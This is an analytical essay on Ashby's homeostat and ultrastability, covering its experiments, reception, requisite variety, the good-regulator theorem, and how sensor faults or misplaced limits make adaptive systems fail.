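Ashby does not give the number of trials in this test. A stable setting is a little harder to find than the table suggests, because the strength of the connections matters as well as their direction. If each unit has an effect of −1 on itself, the ring is stable only when the product of its three connections lies between −8 and 1. If the direction is right but the connections are too strong, the ring overshoots by more each time round. A stepping switch that reversed the connection but made it very strong would have had to step again.

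Ashby used the result to interpret some surprising surgical experiments. Roger Sperry cut the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm, and rejoined them crossed over. When the nerves had grown back, the animal's arm movements were badly uncoordinated, but they improved until it could get about almost normally. Ashby saw the crossed nerves as a reversal in the environment of the cerebral cortex, like the operator's reversal in the ring, and he thought the cortex compensated with a reversal of its own. He had to assume that clumsy movement excites the brain strongly enough to make step-mechanisms jump. Both the monkey and the homeostat recovered, but the monkey improved gradually, which the homeostat cannot do.

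### Training by punishment

Ashby also treated training as a case of ultrastability. In training, what happens to the animal depends on what it does. Pavlov's conditioning experiments lacked this feedback, because the experimenter chose the stimuli beforehand and the food came whatever the dog did. Ashby cited an experiment by Culler and colleagues that began without feedback and then added it. They first sounded a tone and shocked a dog's leg, and after a few sessions the tone made the dog struggle and pull its leg back. They then gave the shock only if the dog had not raised its foot, and the general struggling soon narrowed to a precise bend of the leg.

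On this view, the trainer is part of the system under study. The trainer can be an assistant who follows the rules blindly, or even a sheet of glass. Ashby gave the example of an aquarium in which glass separated a pike from some minnows, so the pike hit its nose every time it charged.

In the homeostat version, Ashby was the trainer and three units were the animal. He pushed magnet 1 and watched magnet 2. If magnet 2 did not move in the opposite direction, he punished the machine by forcing magnet 3 past its critical state, which made the step-mechanisms change value. In the first two tests, magnet 2 moved in the same direction as magnet 1, and he punished the machine each time. In the third, it moved in the opposite direction, so he left magnet 3 alone. The machine gave the required response in the fourth and fifth tests too.

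The last two tests add little, because nothing had changed the machine's settings since the third. Reaching the right response after two punishments is also unremarkable. If each punishment produces one new setting with an even chance of being right, two or fewer will be enough three times out of four. The demonstration is more useful for explaining punishment in terms of stability. Ashby pointed out that, if we count the trainer as part of the system, "punishing" a response means making it unstable. The machine then drops that response as it would any other unstable field.

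This also means that the trainer needed only to recognise the wrong response and have a way to push an essential variable out of range. He did not have to know which connection to change, or in which direction.

### What the tests establish

The tests show that a machine can recover from a changed connection without information about which one changed, and that it does so by the process Ashby had described. Asaro calls this a sufficiency argument, which holds that if an inorganic mechanism can do something, the ability is not unique to living things. He considers the argument fairly weak, but important when psychologists were still disputing whether behaviour could be explained mechanically.

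Asaro also observes that Ashby could have shown mathematically everything the homeostat proved. I think this slightly understates what the machine showed. The mathematics assumes that the units are identical, that their outputs are exactly proportional to deviation, and that inertia can be ignored. The homeostat was built from old radar parts and troughs of water, and its search worked even though none of these assumptions was quite true of it.

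However, the tests provide very little evidence of how reliably the machine recovers. None of the four tests used all four of the machine's units. Ashby called the one-unit trace "typical", but he did not report how many runs he made, how many trials they took on average, or how often the machine failed to settle. The longest search with a stated length took four trials. The traces do not show how the machine would have done with all its units connected and the stepping switches controlling all its inputs.

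The disturbances were also rather alike. In three of the four tests the operator reversed a polarity, which a random switch often corrects quickly. Ashby did try stranger changes, such as tying two magnets together with a glass fibre or repeatedly alternating between two environments.

After the operator's reversal, the homeostat gave its new response every time he pushed a magnet, and Ashby thought this might count as an elementary form of memory. But he acknowledged that if the machine adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it has usually lost its old setting and has to search again from scratch. He contrasted this with a child, who can learn what two times three is without forgetting two times two.

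### Turing's suggestion and later simulations

In November 1946 Alan Turing, who was working on an early digital computer called the ACE, advised Ashby in a letter reproduced on ashby.info to "do your experiments on the ACE, instead of building a special machine". Turing explained that, with suitable instructions, the ACE could in theory model any other machine, so it could try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them as Ashby had described.

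Ashby went ahead with his own machine. On 19 November 1946 he wrote in his notebook that he had been trying to develop further principles for "my machine to illustrate stability" (quoted in British Library, 2016). This was reasonable at the time, because engineers were still building the first digital computers. He did not dispute Turing's point, and in a later letter, which Archives Hub summarises, he told Turing that he had built the homeostat and thought the ACE could imitate it.

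Researchers have since simulated the homeostat, as Turing proposed. Stefano Franchi (2013), in *Homeostats for the 21st Century?*, simulated the machine with its two feedback loops and its random switching of parameters. His first results confirmed Ashby's overall findings, although he concluded that Ashby's claims about adaptation need to be slightly weakened. That seems fair, since those claims rested on a handful of traces. Battle, in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, simulated a robot controlled by an unmodified homeostat and found that it took longer to reach equilibrium when units were added and less time when connections were removed.

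Simulation can fill the main gap in Ashby's evidence, because a program can run the same test thousands of times and count the failures. It is less useful for checking whether the process works with imperfect real parts, because a program reproduces their imperfections only if somebody has thought to include them.

### Reception

Ashby first showed the homeostat in public at a meeting of the Electroencephalography Society in 1948. In an article that December, he speculated that a perfected version might play chess with more subtlety than its designer. The following month, *Time* magazine called it the closest thing to a synthetic brain yet designed. The recorded tests showed that the machine could recover when someone reversed a wire, but they came nowhere near justifying Ashby's speculation or *Time*'s description.

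In March 1952 Ashby presented his ideas at the ninth of the Macy conferences, ten meetings held between 1946 and 1953 that did much to establish cybernetics. His contribution, "Homeostasis", takes up 36 pages of the proceedings, according to ashby.info. Norbert Wiener, whose book *Cybernetics* had given the field its name, admired Ashby's work. The British Library records that he praised it in print and ranked the idea of a random mechanism that finds its own purpose by learning among the great philosophical contributions of the time.

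W. Grey Walter, a brain physiologist in Bristol, was less respectful. In 1948 he had built a small wheeled robot called the Tortoise, which steered towards lights and backed away from obstacles. According to Asaro, Walter liked to call the Tortoise an electronic animal and the homeostat an electronic vegetable. He also compared the homeostat to a cat by the fireside that stirs only when something disturbs it, then finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep.

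The joke is serious in one respect, because the Tortoise explores when nothing is wrong, while the homeostat does nothing until a magnet moves. An animal that only removed disturbances would be strange. But Walter's robot had fixed connections between its sensors and motors, so if somebody had reversed one of them, the Tortoise could not have corrected it.

The more lasting influence was on search methods. Asaro reports that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, credited Ashby in 1961 with originating the idea of random search, which many later programs used.

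Franchi's article revived the argument about passivity. He took the homeostat to express a view of life as passive and controlled from outside, which conflicts with later theories that treat autonomy as the defining feature of living things. Several commentators disagreed. *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby* (2013) argues that the essential variables stay constant in homeostasis, but that the organism may be very active in keeping them so. *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* adds that Ashby was investigating adaptation, which is a different subject from autonomy. Franchi replied in his *Author's Response* that he was proposing to explore what a passive form of life would be like, not claiming that life in general is passive.

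I think the commentators have the stronger argument about Ashby. His cat by the fire adapts by getting up and moving, and his definition of adaptation does not limit how active an animal may be. The homeostat comes to rest mainly because its surroundings are a few other magnets, which stay still once they have settled. *Interpreting Ashby* also argues against treating the machine as Ashby's last word on homeostasis or as an adequate model of the brain. Ashby had said much the same in 1952, when he wrote that anyone who had to wait, like a homeostat, for a single field to supply all of an adult's adaptation "would wait for ever".

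## Designing for known and for unforeseen disturbances

Any engineer could have listed a reversed wire as a possible fault before building the homeostat. After the machine was finished, Ashby also tried complications that nobody had thought of before. In one test, he tied two magnets together with a light glass fibre so that they could move only as a pair.

### The glass-fibre test

Three units were connected and stable at the start, and magnet 1 came back when Ashby pushed it. He then attached the fibre between magnets 1 and 2. The system was no longer stable at the old setting, so the magnets diverged, and the stepping switches moved until they reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place. Another push confirmed this. When Ashby removed the fibre, the system became unstable again.

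So the machine adapted to a constraint that nobody had listed. Its new setting, in Ashby's words, "took notice of" the fibre and depended on it to keep the system stable.

The two-magnet equations from the earlier tests reproduce this behaviour. There b and c were the units' effects on each other, and free magnets were stable if bc was less than 1. Tied magnets share a single position y, and the forces on them, including each unit's effect of −1 on itself, add up:

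2 dy/dτ = (b + c − 2)y

The tied pair is therefore stable if b + c is less than 2. Suppose c is −1 and a stepping switch controls b.

| Value of b | Magnets free | Magnets tied |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | stable | run away |
| −2 | run away | stable |
| 1 | stable | stable |

If b starts at 4, attaching the fibre causes a runaway. If the switch then lands on −2, the system becomes stable again, but only until someone removes the fibre. A value of 1 would have been stable with or without it. The search stops at any setting that works now, so whether the system ends up depending on the fibre is a matter of luck. If the switch offers values spread evenly from −5 to 5, half of those that are stable with the fibre attached will fail when it is removed.

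### Why the setting suits conditions nobody listed

Ashby thought the result might surprise a casual observer but was in fact inevitable. His reasoning starts from the point that an indefinitely large number of parameters affect any system, and that people take most of them for granted. An engineer assumes without saying so that the moving parts carry no electric charge, and a physiologist assumes that the tissue contains no unusual drug. These unstated conditions affect the outcome just as much as the stated ones. The argument can be set out in four steps:

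1. An ultrastable system keeps or drops a setting according to whether the essential variables reach a critical state.
2. Whether they reach one depends on every condition in force, including those that nobody has listed.
3. A setting that ends the search must therefore keep the essential variables in range under all of those conditions together.
4. So the setting that the system keeps suits the unlisted conditions as well as the listed ones.

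The argument does not depend on the homeostat diagnosing the disturbance. Nothing in the machine represented the fibre, and the machine would have responded in the same way to a bent pivot or thicker water.

"Inevitable" is too strong, though, if it means that the machine was bound to recover. The third step describes a setting that ends the search, but the search may never end. The conclusion also applies only to the conditions at the time and does not guarantee anything about the next change, as the removal of the fibre showed.

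### What the designer must still foresee

An ultrastable system can work without anyone predicting the disturbance, finding its cause or working out the remedy, but its designer must get several other things right beforehand.

- The essential variables must be the ones that matter. The homeostat's relays responded to the angles of the magnets, so a fault that overheated a valve without moving a magnet would not have started a search.
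- The critical states must lie inside the fatal limits, with enough room between them. Badly placed limits came first when Ashby listed the ways in which an ultrastable system can fail.
- The repertoire must contain a setting that works. Jennings had attached the same condition to his account of *Stentor*, writing that the animal would finally reach a condition that relieved it, "provided such a condition exists".
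- The search must have time to reach that setting, which may be one among very many.
- The system must be able to survive the trials that fail. A wrong setting can do more damage than the original disturbance.

The second and last of these are harder to satisfy than they look, because the room needed depends on how fast the unforeseen disturbance drives the variable. In the reversed-sign example, x grew as x′ = 3x and the step-mechanism jumped at x = 1. Suppose that x = 2 is fatal and that the first new setting is as bad as the old one. The system then has ln(2)/3 ≈ 0.23 seconds to try another, or half as long if a different disturbance doubles the rate of growth. A switch as slow as the homeostat's, which took at least two seconds per step, would let x reach about 400 before the system tried a second new setting. A designer who does not know what the disturbance will be therefore still has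 to assume something about its speed.

The second feedback loop must also survive the disturbance. The fibre changed how the magnets moved but left the relays and stepping switches intact. If Ashby had instead cut the wire that powered the switches, the magnets would have run to the ends of their travel and stayed there. The fourfold argument above does not cover this case, because its first step depends on the mechanism for dropping settings still working.

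### Designing for disturbances on a list

The usual alternative is to list the expected faults and prepare a response to each. In the reversed-sign example, a designer could install a sensor on the linkage and add a rule that changes s to −1 when the sensor detects a reversal. If the sensor detects the reversal while x is 0.1, x goes straight back towards zero, whereas the ultrastable system does not respond until x reaches 1. A prepared response is faster and involves no failed trials, but it works only for listed faults that the sensors identify correctly.

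In robust control, the engineer states a range of conditions and chooses one fixed controller that works throughout it. Suppose x′ = x + bu as before, with u = −kx, so that x′ = (1 − bk)x. If the engineer knows only that b lies between 0.5 and 2, setting k = 3 returns x to zero throughout that range. The slowest return is x′ = −0.5x and the fastest is x′ = −5x. The engineer can prove this before switching the system on, and the system never has to try a bad setting. But no fixed k works for both b = 1 and b = −1, since the first needs k above 1 and the second needs k below −1. If the sign of b might reverse, something in the controller has to be able to change.

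In *Robustness*, a review of the idea in physics and biology, Lesne (2008) argues that the word has meaning only for a specified feature and a specified set of perturbations. For an ultrastable system, that set consists of all the changes for which the repertoire holds a working setting that the search can reach in time. Because this condition defines the set, designers do not have to list its members, and the system can be robust to disturbances they did not foresee. However, they cannot easily check whether a particular disturbance belongs to the set until that disturbance arrives.

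Lesne also distinguishes robustness from resilience. A robust feature persists through the disturbance, while a resilient one returns after a period in a markedly different state. The homeostat is resilient in this sense, because its magnets must swing out of range before the switches move. Lesne adds that the difference disappears if the observer allows more tolerance and a longer time. A few seconds out of range may not matter for a magnet in a trough, but an aircraft close to the ground may crash before it can recover.

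The glass fibre also shows why a list of parameter values can be incomplete in principle, since it turned magnets 1 and 2 from separate variables into one. The mathematician Erica Jen used changes of this sort to distinguish robustness from stability. In her account, stability concerns small disturbances to the quantities of a specified model, while robustness also concerns changes in what a system is made of, how its parts connect, and what its designers assumed about its surroundings. Lesne likewise finds changes of constitution, such as the removal of a link from a network, far harder to formalise than changes of parameter. Ashby's four steps apply to both kinds of change, because they refer only to the effect on the essential variables.

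Designing well for expected disturbances can even make a system more vulnerable to others. Around 2000 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle described this trade-off under the name "highly optimised tolerance". They modelled a forest on a grid where sparks fall more often in some places than in others. When they arranged the trees to save as much timber as possible, firebreaks were concentrated where sparks were common, and large unbroken stands remained elsewhere. This forest withstood the expected fires very well but was highly sensitive to a change in where the sparks fell.

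Suppose four narrow firebreaks divide a strip of 100 trees into five stands, and a spark burns the whole stand it lands in. If 90 per cent of sparks fall among the first 20 trees, an owner who divides those 20 into three equal stands and the other 80 into two will lose an average of 10 trees per fire, compared with 20 if the breaks were evenly spaced. If the pattern then changes and 90 per cent of sparks fall among the other 80 trees, the owner's layout will lose about 37 trees per fire, while the even one will still lose 20.

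An ultrastable system can also be fragile in this way. With b = −2, the tied magnets were in an arrangement that suited one set of conditions and failed in another. But an ultrastable system can abandon an arrangement after it fails. A forest owner who moved the firebreaks after every large fire would have the same advantage, but would have to suffer at least one large fire first.

### The autopilot and the count of specifications

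Ashby also used his wrongly connected autopilot to compare how much care the two kinds of design require. An ordinary autopilot needs a correct connection to the ailerons, the hinged wing surfaces that control roll. If the connection is reversed, the autopilot will "persist in its wrong action to the very end".

Ashby concluded that an ultrastable pilot "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random". Whether this is safe depends on the conditions listed above. At the homeostat's pace, four wrong settings in a row would mean eight to twelve seconds of faulty control. That might be tolerable in a gentle roll at high altitude, but it is unlikely to be tolerable during a landing.

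He also made a more general claim about how much a designer has to specify. By his reckoning, stabilising a linear system of n variables requires the simultaneous adjustment of at least n parameters, so a system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments. An ultrastable system of the same size needs about six items:

1. The organism and its environment together form a state-determined system.
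2. The system is active.
3. Someone, or natural selection, has defined the essential variables.
4. The system has step-mechanisms.
5. The critical states of the step-mechanisms are all similar.
6. The critical states stand in the right relation to the limits of the essential variables.

Ashby wanted to show that a limited number of genes could specify an adaptive brain. He argued that a growing organism can apply the same few rules to however many parts it has. He accepted that more than six genes would probably be involved.

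Comparing these two numbers is unfair because the thousand are individual parameter values, while the six are general requirements, some of which take a good deal of work to meet. To provide step-mechanisms, a designer must choose a repertoire that contains a solution. Defining the essential variables may take many separate decisions. The first requirement depends partly on the surroundings, so a designer cannot build it into the system.

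Ashby also allowed repetition on only one side of his comparison, though a conventional designer can state one rule for a thousand units too. If each unit receives 999 inputs, none stronger than 1, then giving every unit an effect of −1,000 on itself guarantees stability. This rule requires a thousand adjustments but only one item of specification. Ashby could reply that such heavy damping would make the system sluggish, contrary to his second item, and that a designer can rarely add damping to the variables of the environment. Both replies have force, but they rest on what the system must do and which parts the designer controls, not on the number of items specified.

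Ashby could fill the homeostat's stepping switches with random values because no single value had to be right. Picking one combination out of 390,625 takes about 18.6 binary choices. A conventional designer makes those choices beforehand, whereas an ultrastable machine settles them while it is running, by replacing combinations that fail.

### Whether a machine can outplay its designer

Ashby's 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* relies on the same transfer of choices. Ashby argued that the designer need not put in the moves, and can instead supply a source of random variation and a process that selects among the results. He was answering an old argument that a machine cannot outplay its designer because it only carries out what the designer has put into it. The difficult part is selecting good moves, since possible moves are easy to produce. If the machine selects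 by the outcome of play, it can arrive at a way of playing that its designer could not have written down.

This explains how a machine could recover from the glass fibre, a disturbance its builder had never considered. The builder supplied a way to vary the settings and a test for them, and the behaviour of the magnets determined which setting passed.

The test also limits how much an ultrastable machine can improve. Suppose that losing a game counts as the critical state and that the machine plays only against its designer. It will discard ways of playing until it reaches one that no longer loses to him, and then it will stop changing. By then it may play slightly better than he does, but it will improve further only if someone supplies stronger opponents or a stricter test.

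### Requisite variety

However the selection works, it is limited to what the repertoire contains. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a lower limit on the size of a repertoire, where "variety" means the number of distinguishable possibilities. He presented the law as a game in which one player chooses a disturbance, the other sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome.

Suppose a disturbance can raise a room's temperature by 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees. The regulator has a weak cooler that removes 2 degrees and a strong one that removes 4, and it can use only one at a time. The table shows how far the room's temperature ends up from its target.

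| Disturbance | Weak cooler | Strong cooler |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −3 |
| +2 | 0 | −2 |
| +3 | +1 | −1 |
| +4 | +2 | 0 |

If the regulator always uses the same cooler, four disturbances give four different outcomes. If it uses the weak cooler for the first two disturbances and the strong one for the others, only two outcomes remain, −1 and 0. No other rule can reduce them to one, because no outcome appears twice in the same column. Four disturbances and two responses therefore give at least 4/2 = 2 outcomes. A single outcome requires four responses, one for each disturbance.

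The law can also be written with the logarithms of these numbers. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version that includes passive protection:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes for the essential variables. K is the variety that buffering removes before the regulator acts, as a tortoise's shell absorbs many kinds of blow. If thick walls made the first two disturbances indistinguishable indoors, and the last two likewise, K would be one binary choice. Two responses could then be enough to produce a single outcome.

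The law requires the repertoire to have one setting for each group of disturbances that needs a different setting, not one for every possible disturbance. An ultrastable system needs no set point, so if −1 and 0 are both acceptable temperatures, two coolers are enough for all four disturbances. Similarly, with s = 1, the controller in the reversed-sign example works for every b above 0.5.

A large repertoire is not sufficient either. An autopilot with a thousand settings that all turn the ailerons in the same direction cannot recover from a reversal, but one with two settings of opposite sign can. The homeostat's 390,625 combinations therefore do not show how many disturbances it could withstand, because many combinations may have the same effect and some disturbances may defeat all of them.

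Under the law, a repertoire may be too small for unforeseen disturbances, but nobody can use the formula to certify that it is large enough, because nobody can count how many groups of these disturbances exist. A designer can add settings that differ in kind from those already there, but each addition may lengthen the search. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* notes that greater variety makes the right action harder to select. The regulator in Ashby's game sees the disturbance before it responds, whereas an ultrastable system has to find a suitable response without that advantage.

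### Must a good regulator contain a model?

A later theorem seems to imply that searching without knowledge cannot produce good regulation. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to move model-making "from optional to compulsory". They concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. Their proof makes these assumptions:

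- The system has a set of possible events and the regulator has a set of possible responses. A fixed rule gives the outcome of each pair.
- The system's events occur with fixed probabilities.
- The regulator's behaviour consists of a probability for each response, given each event.
- Success means making the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs.
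- Among equally successful regulators, the theorem is about the simplest, which never chooses at random between responses.

The main step of the proof shows that an optimal regulator never lets one event lead to two different outcomes. Suppose a regulator lets the same event lead sometimes to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B, and that over all events A occurs 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. The entropy of the outcomes is then about 0.97 bits. If the regulator gave the response leading to A more often, so that the split became 70 to 30, the entropy would fall to about 0.88 bits. The original regulator was therefore not optimal. Once each event leads to only one outcome, we can keep just one response for each event without changing the result. The regulator's responses are then a function of the system's events, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

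This is a very weak sense of "model". In the room with two coolers, the best rule, "weak for +1 and +2, strong for +3 and +4", counts as a model although it doesn't predict how the temperature will change. The function may even assign the same response to every event. According to the paper's abstract, the regulator will be isomorphic with the system, which normally means a one-to-one match of structure, but the proof establishes only a function that may lose most of the detail. The mathematician John Baez has doubted whether the proof supports the title. Conant and Ashby saw the danger themselves, remarking that one could make almost any assertion true by adjusting the definitions of "model" and "isomorphism".

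A separate problem is that the measure of success, low entropy, requires outcomes to be alike but not to be good. A regulator that always held a patient's temperature at the same fatal level would have an outcome entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby also mention a criterion closer to ultrastability, which is whether the outcome falls within a set of good events, but they do not use it in their proof.

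Blind search is consistent with Conant and Ashby's theorem, which describes the simplest optimal regulator but not how to arrive at it. They allow that a model may develop as the regulator improves. When a search has ended, the homeostat's response is a function of the positions of its magnets, so it may satisfy their definition even though no one built a model into it. It also need not be optimal, because the search stops at the first setting that works. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* treats the theorem as equivalent to the principle that a regulator must know which action to select, and points out that without this knowledge it has to act blindly. That is correct for the first trial, but an ultrastable system keeps a setting that works, so it does not have to repeat the selection while conditions stay the same.

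The assumption of fixed probabilities matters most for unforeseen disturbances. Conant and Ashby extend the theorem to conditions that drift slowly, where the best regulator's model has to change with them. But adding a glass fibre to the machine changes the conditions suddenly. The old function is then wrong, and the theorem does not cover the period in which the machine searches for a new one.

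Conant and Ashby also called error-controlled regulation, which waits for an error before responding, "primitive and demonstrably inferior" to regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance. Their example is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. A centre in its brain generates more heat when the blood cools, but this is only a reserve. The cow's blood temperature rises without falling first, because its skin has already detected the cold. Ultrastability is error-controlled. The homeostat could not detect glass fibres, and its relays closed only after a magnet had swung too far. Where a designer can foresee and detect a cause, a prepared response will usually be better.

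## What the system protects, and how that goes wrong

An ultrastable system reacts only after an error, so it depends on how errors are defined. The theory of ultrastability does not include a way to choose which quantities a system should protect or what their limits should be. Ashby took both as given, although he knew that the system fails if they are wrong.

Ashby did not think such failures counted against his theory. The designer of a calculating machine, he pointed out, wants it to work better than a brain and does not much care how. Ashby wanted to copy the brain, including its characteristic mistakes, so an ultrastable system that went wrong where animals go wrong was evidence that the copy was accurate. This is a reasonable argument about brains, but it does not help an engineer whose machine has to keep working.

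### Limits in the wrong place

Strychnine is intensely bitter, so an animal that bites into it spits it out. A tasteless poison does not stimulate any nerve fibre strongly, so the animal keeps chewing and swallowing. Both poisons can kill, but only the bitter one pushes some quantity past a critical state while the animal still has time to act.

One of Ashby's examples is a seven-year-old girl whom the physicians Boyd and Nie described in 1949. She seemed healthy except that she could not feel pain. When she was a year old, her parents noticed that her arm was crooked, and X-rays showed a recent fracture and dislocation. She had not complained, and she showed no pain when doctors set the bones without an anaesthetic. Three months later she had the same injury in her right elbow. At the seaside she crawled over rocks until she had torn the skin from her hands and knees. At home her mother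 several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against the hot stove.

Heat and force could injure the girl as easily as any other child, but she lacked a signal that would change her behaviour before the damage became serious. Her calm was therefore no evidence that she was safe. Likewise, an ultrastable machine may stop searching while it is still in danger.

### Sudden fatal changes

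In the homeostat's successful tests, the magnets moved continuously, so they always passed through a critical state before reaching anything worse. Ashby then imagined connecting the machine to a relay that would act only if the machine passed through one arbitrarily chosen state. The relay would then release a powerful spring that dragged the magnets away from their central positions. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that state, because every magnet would be within its limits until the spring was released.

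Tightening the limits helps only if the builder is lucky or knows about the spring. Suppose the critical state is at x = 1 and the spring goes off at x = 0.8. A critical state at 0.7 would start a search before the spring went off, but a builder who chose 0.7 for that reason would have foreseen the disturbance. If the trigger depended on a quantity that no relay tracked, no limit on x would give a warning.

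Animals have the same weakness, and other animals exploit it. A stalking cat keeps the landscape looking peaceful for as long as it can, then attacks as suddenly as it can. A good trap also gives no warning. Ashby added that anyone poisoning vermin must make sure the first dose is lethal, presumably because a rat that survives may avoid the bait.

This last example shows that the method can work even when a disturbance is sudden. The pike in the aquarium had no warning of the glass, but hitting it only hurt the pike's nose, so the pike could learn from it. A designer who cannot predict sudden failures may still be able to make them survivable, for example by limiting how much force any one part can apply.

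### Trials that are too short or too long

An ultrastable system can also fail by ending a good trial too soon or continuing a bad one too long. Ashby noted that scientists knew little about how long an animal should ideally continue a trial, though animals clearly make both mistakes.

In the reversed-sign example, x grows as x′ = 3x. If the critical state is at x = 1 and the fatal limit is at x = 3, the system has ln(3)/3 ≈ 0.37 seconds after reaching the critical state to find a setting that stops the growth. The homeostat's switches were far too slow for that, but its magnets could reach the end of their travel without harm.

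Very short trials do not solve the problem. Suppose each trial lasts 0.1 seconds, the first new setting is as bad as the old one, and the second is good and gives x′ = −x. During the bad trial, x rises from 1 to about 1.35. The good setting needs 0.3 seconds to bring x back to 1, but x has fallen only to 1.22 when its trial ends. If the mechanism jumps whenever x is still out of range at the end of a trial, it will discard the good setting.

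Longer trials do not help either. A bad trial of length d takes x up to e³ᵈ, and a good setting then needs 3d to bring it back, so the system rejects a good setting that follows even one bad trial. A designer could have the mechanism wait while x is falling, but it would then have to measure the direction of x as well as its size. Another remedy is a physical stop, like the end of the magnets' travel. With a stop at x = 1.5, the good setting could bring x back within ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41 seconds, so any trial longer than that would give it enough time.

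Moving the critical state inwards gains little time. Because x grows exponentially, each halving of the limit adds only ln(2)/3 ≈ 0.23 seconds. A limit of 0.5 gives 0.60 seconds before x becomes fatal, and a limit of 0.25 gives 0.83. The tighter limit also causes false alarms. If a harmless push moves x to 0.3, the system abandons a stable field that would have corrected it and has to search for another.

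Ashby's list of failures also included environments with many closely linked variables, which mainly lengthen the search.

### Whoever alters the sensor alters the goal

Even with well-placed limits and enough time, an ultrastable system protects only the values its sensors report. Ashby showed this with a system *U* that acts on an outside quantity *a*. A sensor converts *a* into a signal *R* and sends *R* back to *U*, whose critical states are at *R* = 0 and *R* = 10.

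If the sensor sends R = 5a − 20, the signal stays between 0 and 10 only while a is between 4 and 6. U discards any setting that lets a leave that range, because R then passes a critical state. U therefore ends up holding a between 4 and 6. If somebody changes the sensor so that it sends R = 5a + 5, the critical states in U stay the same, but they now confine a to the range from −1 to 1, so U holds a near 0.

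For any sensor of the form R = 5a + b, the middle of the permitted range is a = 1 − b/5. Ashby concluded that anything that controls b controls the goal. Changing the sensor's sensitivity also matters, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Signal from the sensor | Values of a that U accepts |
|---|---|
| R = 5a − 20 | 4 to 6 |
| R = 5a + 5 | −1 to 1 |
| R = a | 0 to 10 |
| R stuck at 5 | any value |

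A sensor that sticks at an acceptable value leaves U in much the same position as the girl at the stove.

Ashby also imagined a mobile ultrastable machine that seeks bright places, an arrangement Battle later simulated. A red filter over its light sensor blocks green light, so the machine seeks red places and avoids green ones. A green filter reverses this. If a device converts temperature into light for the sensor, the machine will seek hot places when heat produces brighter light, and cold places when heat produces dimmer light.

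A simple change can redirect complicated behaviour. Ashby applied this idea to sex hormones. A hormone with only two effective levels can switch a mammal between only two goals, however complex the animal's behaviour in pursuing each one. That complexity comes from the nervous system the hormone acts on.

Ashby also needed his analysis of sensors to support a weak point in his account of surgical experiments. An investigator named Marina had detached the inner and outer muscles of a monkey's eyeball and reattached them the wrong way round. When the wound healed, the two eyes still moved together. As with Sperry's spider monkey, Ashby had to assume that a departure from normal, here from binocular vision, makes step-mechanisms jump. He showed that a nervous system could protect such a quantity if it had a suitable internal connection, but not that the monkey had one. If a theorist may add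 a sensor for whatever an animal turns out to preserve, ultrastability can explain, after the fact, almost any recovery.

### When the reading is in range and the quantity is not

Because U responds to R, the quantity that matters can be far out of range while R is well within its own. Suppose that a must stay below 6.5 and that the sensor drifts from R = 5a − 20 to R = 5a − 30. When a reaches 7, R is 5, the middle of its range, so the system fails without starting a search for new settings.

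A sudden shift in the sensor can do more harm. Suppose a is safely at 5 when the shift happens. R drops to −5, which is past a critical state, so U discards a setting that was working and keeps searching until it finds one that holds a between 6 and 8. A thermostat with a faulty thermometer also heats or cools toward the wrong temperature, but it may be too weak to get there, whereas an ultrastable system can replace its own settings until one reaches the wrong value.

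The search may also end at a setting that acts on the sensor instead of the quantity it measures. If one of a heater's settings blows warm air straight at the thermometer, the search will end there even though the room stays cold. Ashby's argument about unlisted conditions also applies here, because a badly placed thermometer is one such condition.

Ashby described an experiment on dogs to show that reward depends on specialised mechanisms whose properties nobody had fully worked out. The experiment also shows that an animal can stop correcting a shortage while the shortage remains. Experimenters made an opening in each dog's gullet so that what it drank never reached its stomach, then deprived the dogs of water for some hours. When offered water, the dogs drank roughly the amount that would have made up the shortage, and then stopped. In an intact dog, drinking that amount normally does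 make up the shortage, so the amount drunk is a good measure of recovery unless the water is kept from reaching the stomach.

Animals can sometimes correct such an error if a different effect reaches them. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan gave his ducklings a tin of water on a black tray each morning. On the sixth morning he left the tin dry, and they made drinking and washing motions in it for about ten minutes. The next day they soon gave up, and on the third day they waddled up to the tin and left. A machine can similarly monitor several quantities that are unlikely to mislead it in the same way, but somebody still has to choose them.

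### Is an ultrastable system governed from outside?

According to Ashby, an animal's species determines which variables are essential and what their limits are, and natural selection can then shape the critical states. In the homeostat, Ashby chose the variables, limits and critical states himself. A magnet at 46 degrees is in no worse condition than one at 44, and 45 degrees is a limit only because he installed a relay that makes it one. Ashby tests whether a variable is essential by looking for changes that grow until the animal is very different, and by that test the angles of the magnets are not essential to the homeostat.

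This difference underlies the dispute about passivity that began with Franchi's *Homeostats for the 21st Century?* Franchi took Ashby to hold that homeostatic adaptation to the environment governs every aspect of every form of life. If that is true, he argued, life is "heteronomous", or ruled from outside. Most Western philosophy instead treats autonomy, or self-rule, as central to human life. Franchi's reading also conflicts with autopoiesis, the theory of biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela that a living thing is a system that continually produces itself. He pointed out that Ashby's recent defenders had adopted both ultrastability and autopoiesis while leaving Ashby's more controversial views in the background.

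The analysis of sensors is good evidence for Franchi's view. If a stranger with a coloured filter can reverse a machine's goal, the goal hardly seems to be the machine's own. Ashby's training experiment also supports his view, because the trainer's rule determined which of the machine's responses would last.

Elsewhere, Ashby makes the organism look much less passive. A dog that treads on a sharp stone cannot move the stone, but it can change its environment greatly by moving its foot. A frog on a bank can make one small jump and move from an environment governed by mechanics to one governed by hydrodynamics. Ashby also warned that a resting state means the variables are constant, not that the machine is inactive. A steam engine running at a steady speed is still working, and a muscle under constant tension is still consuming energy.

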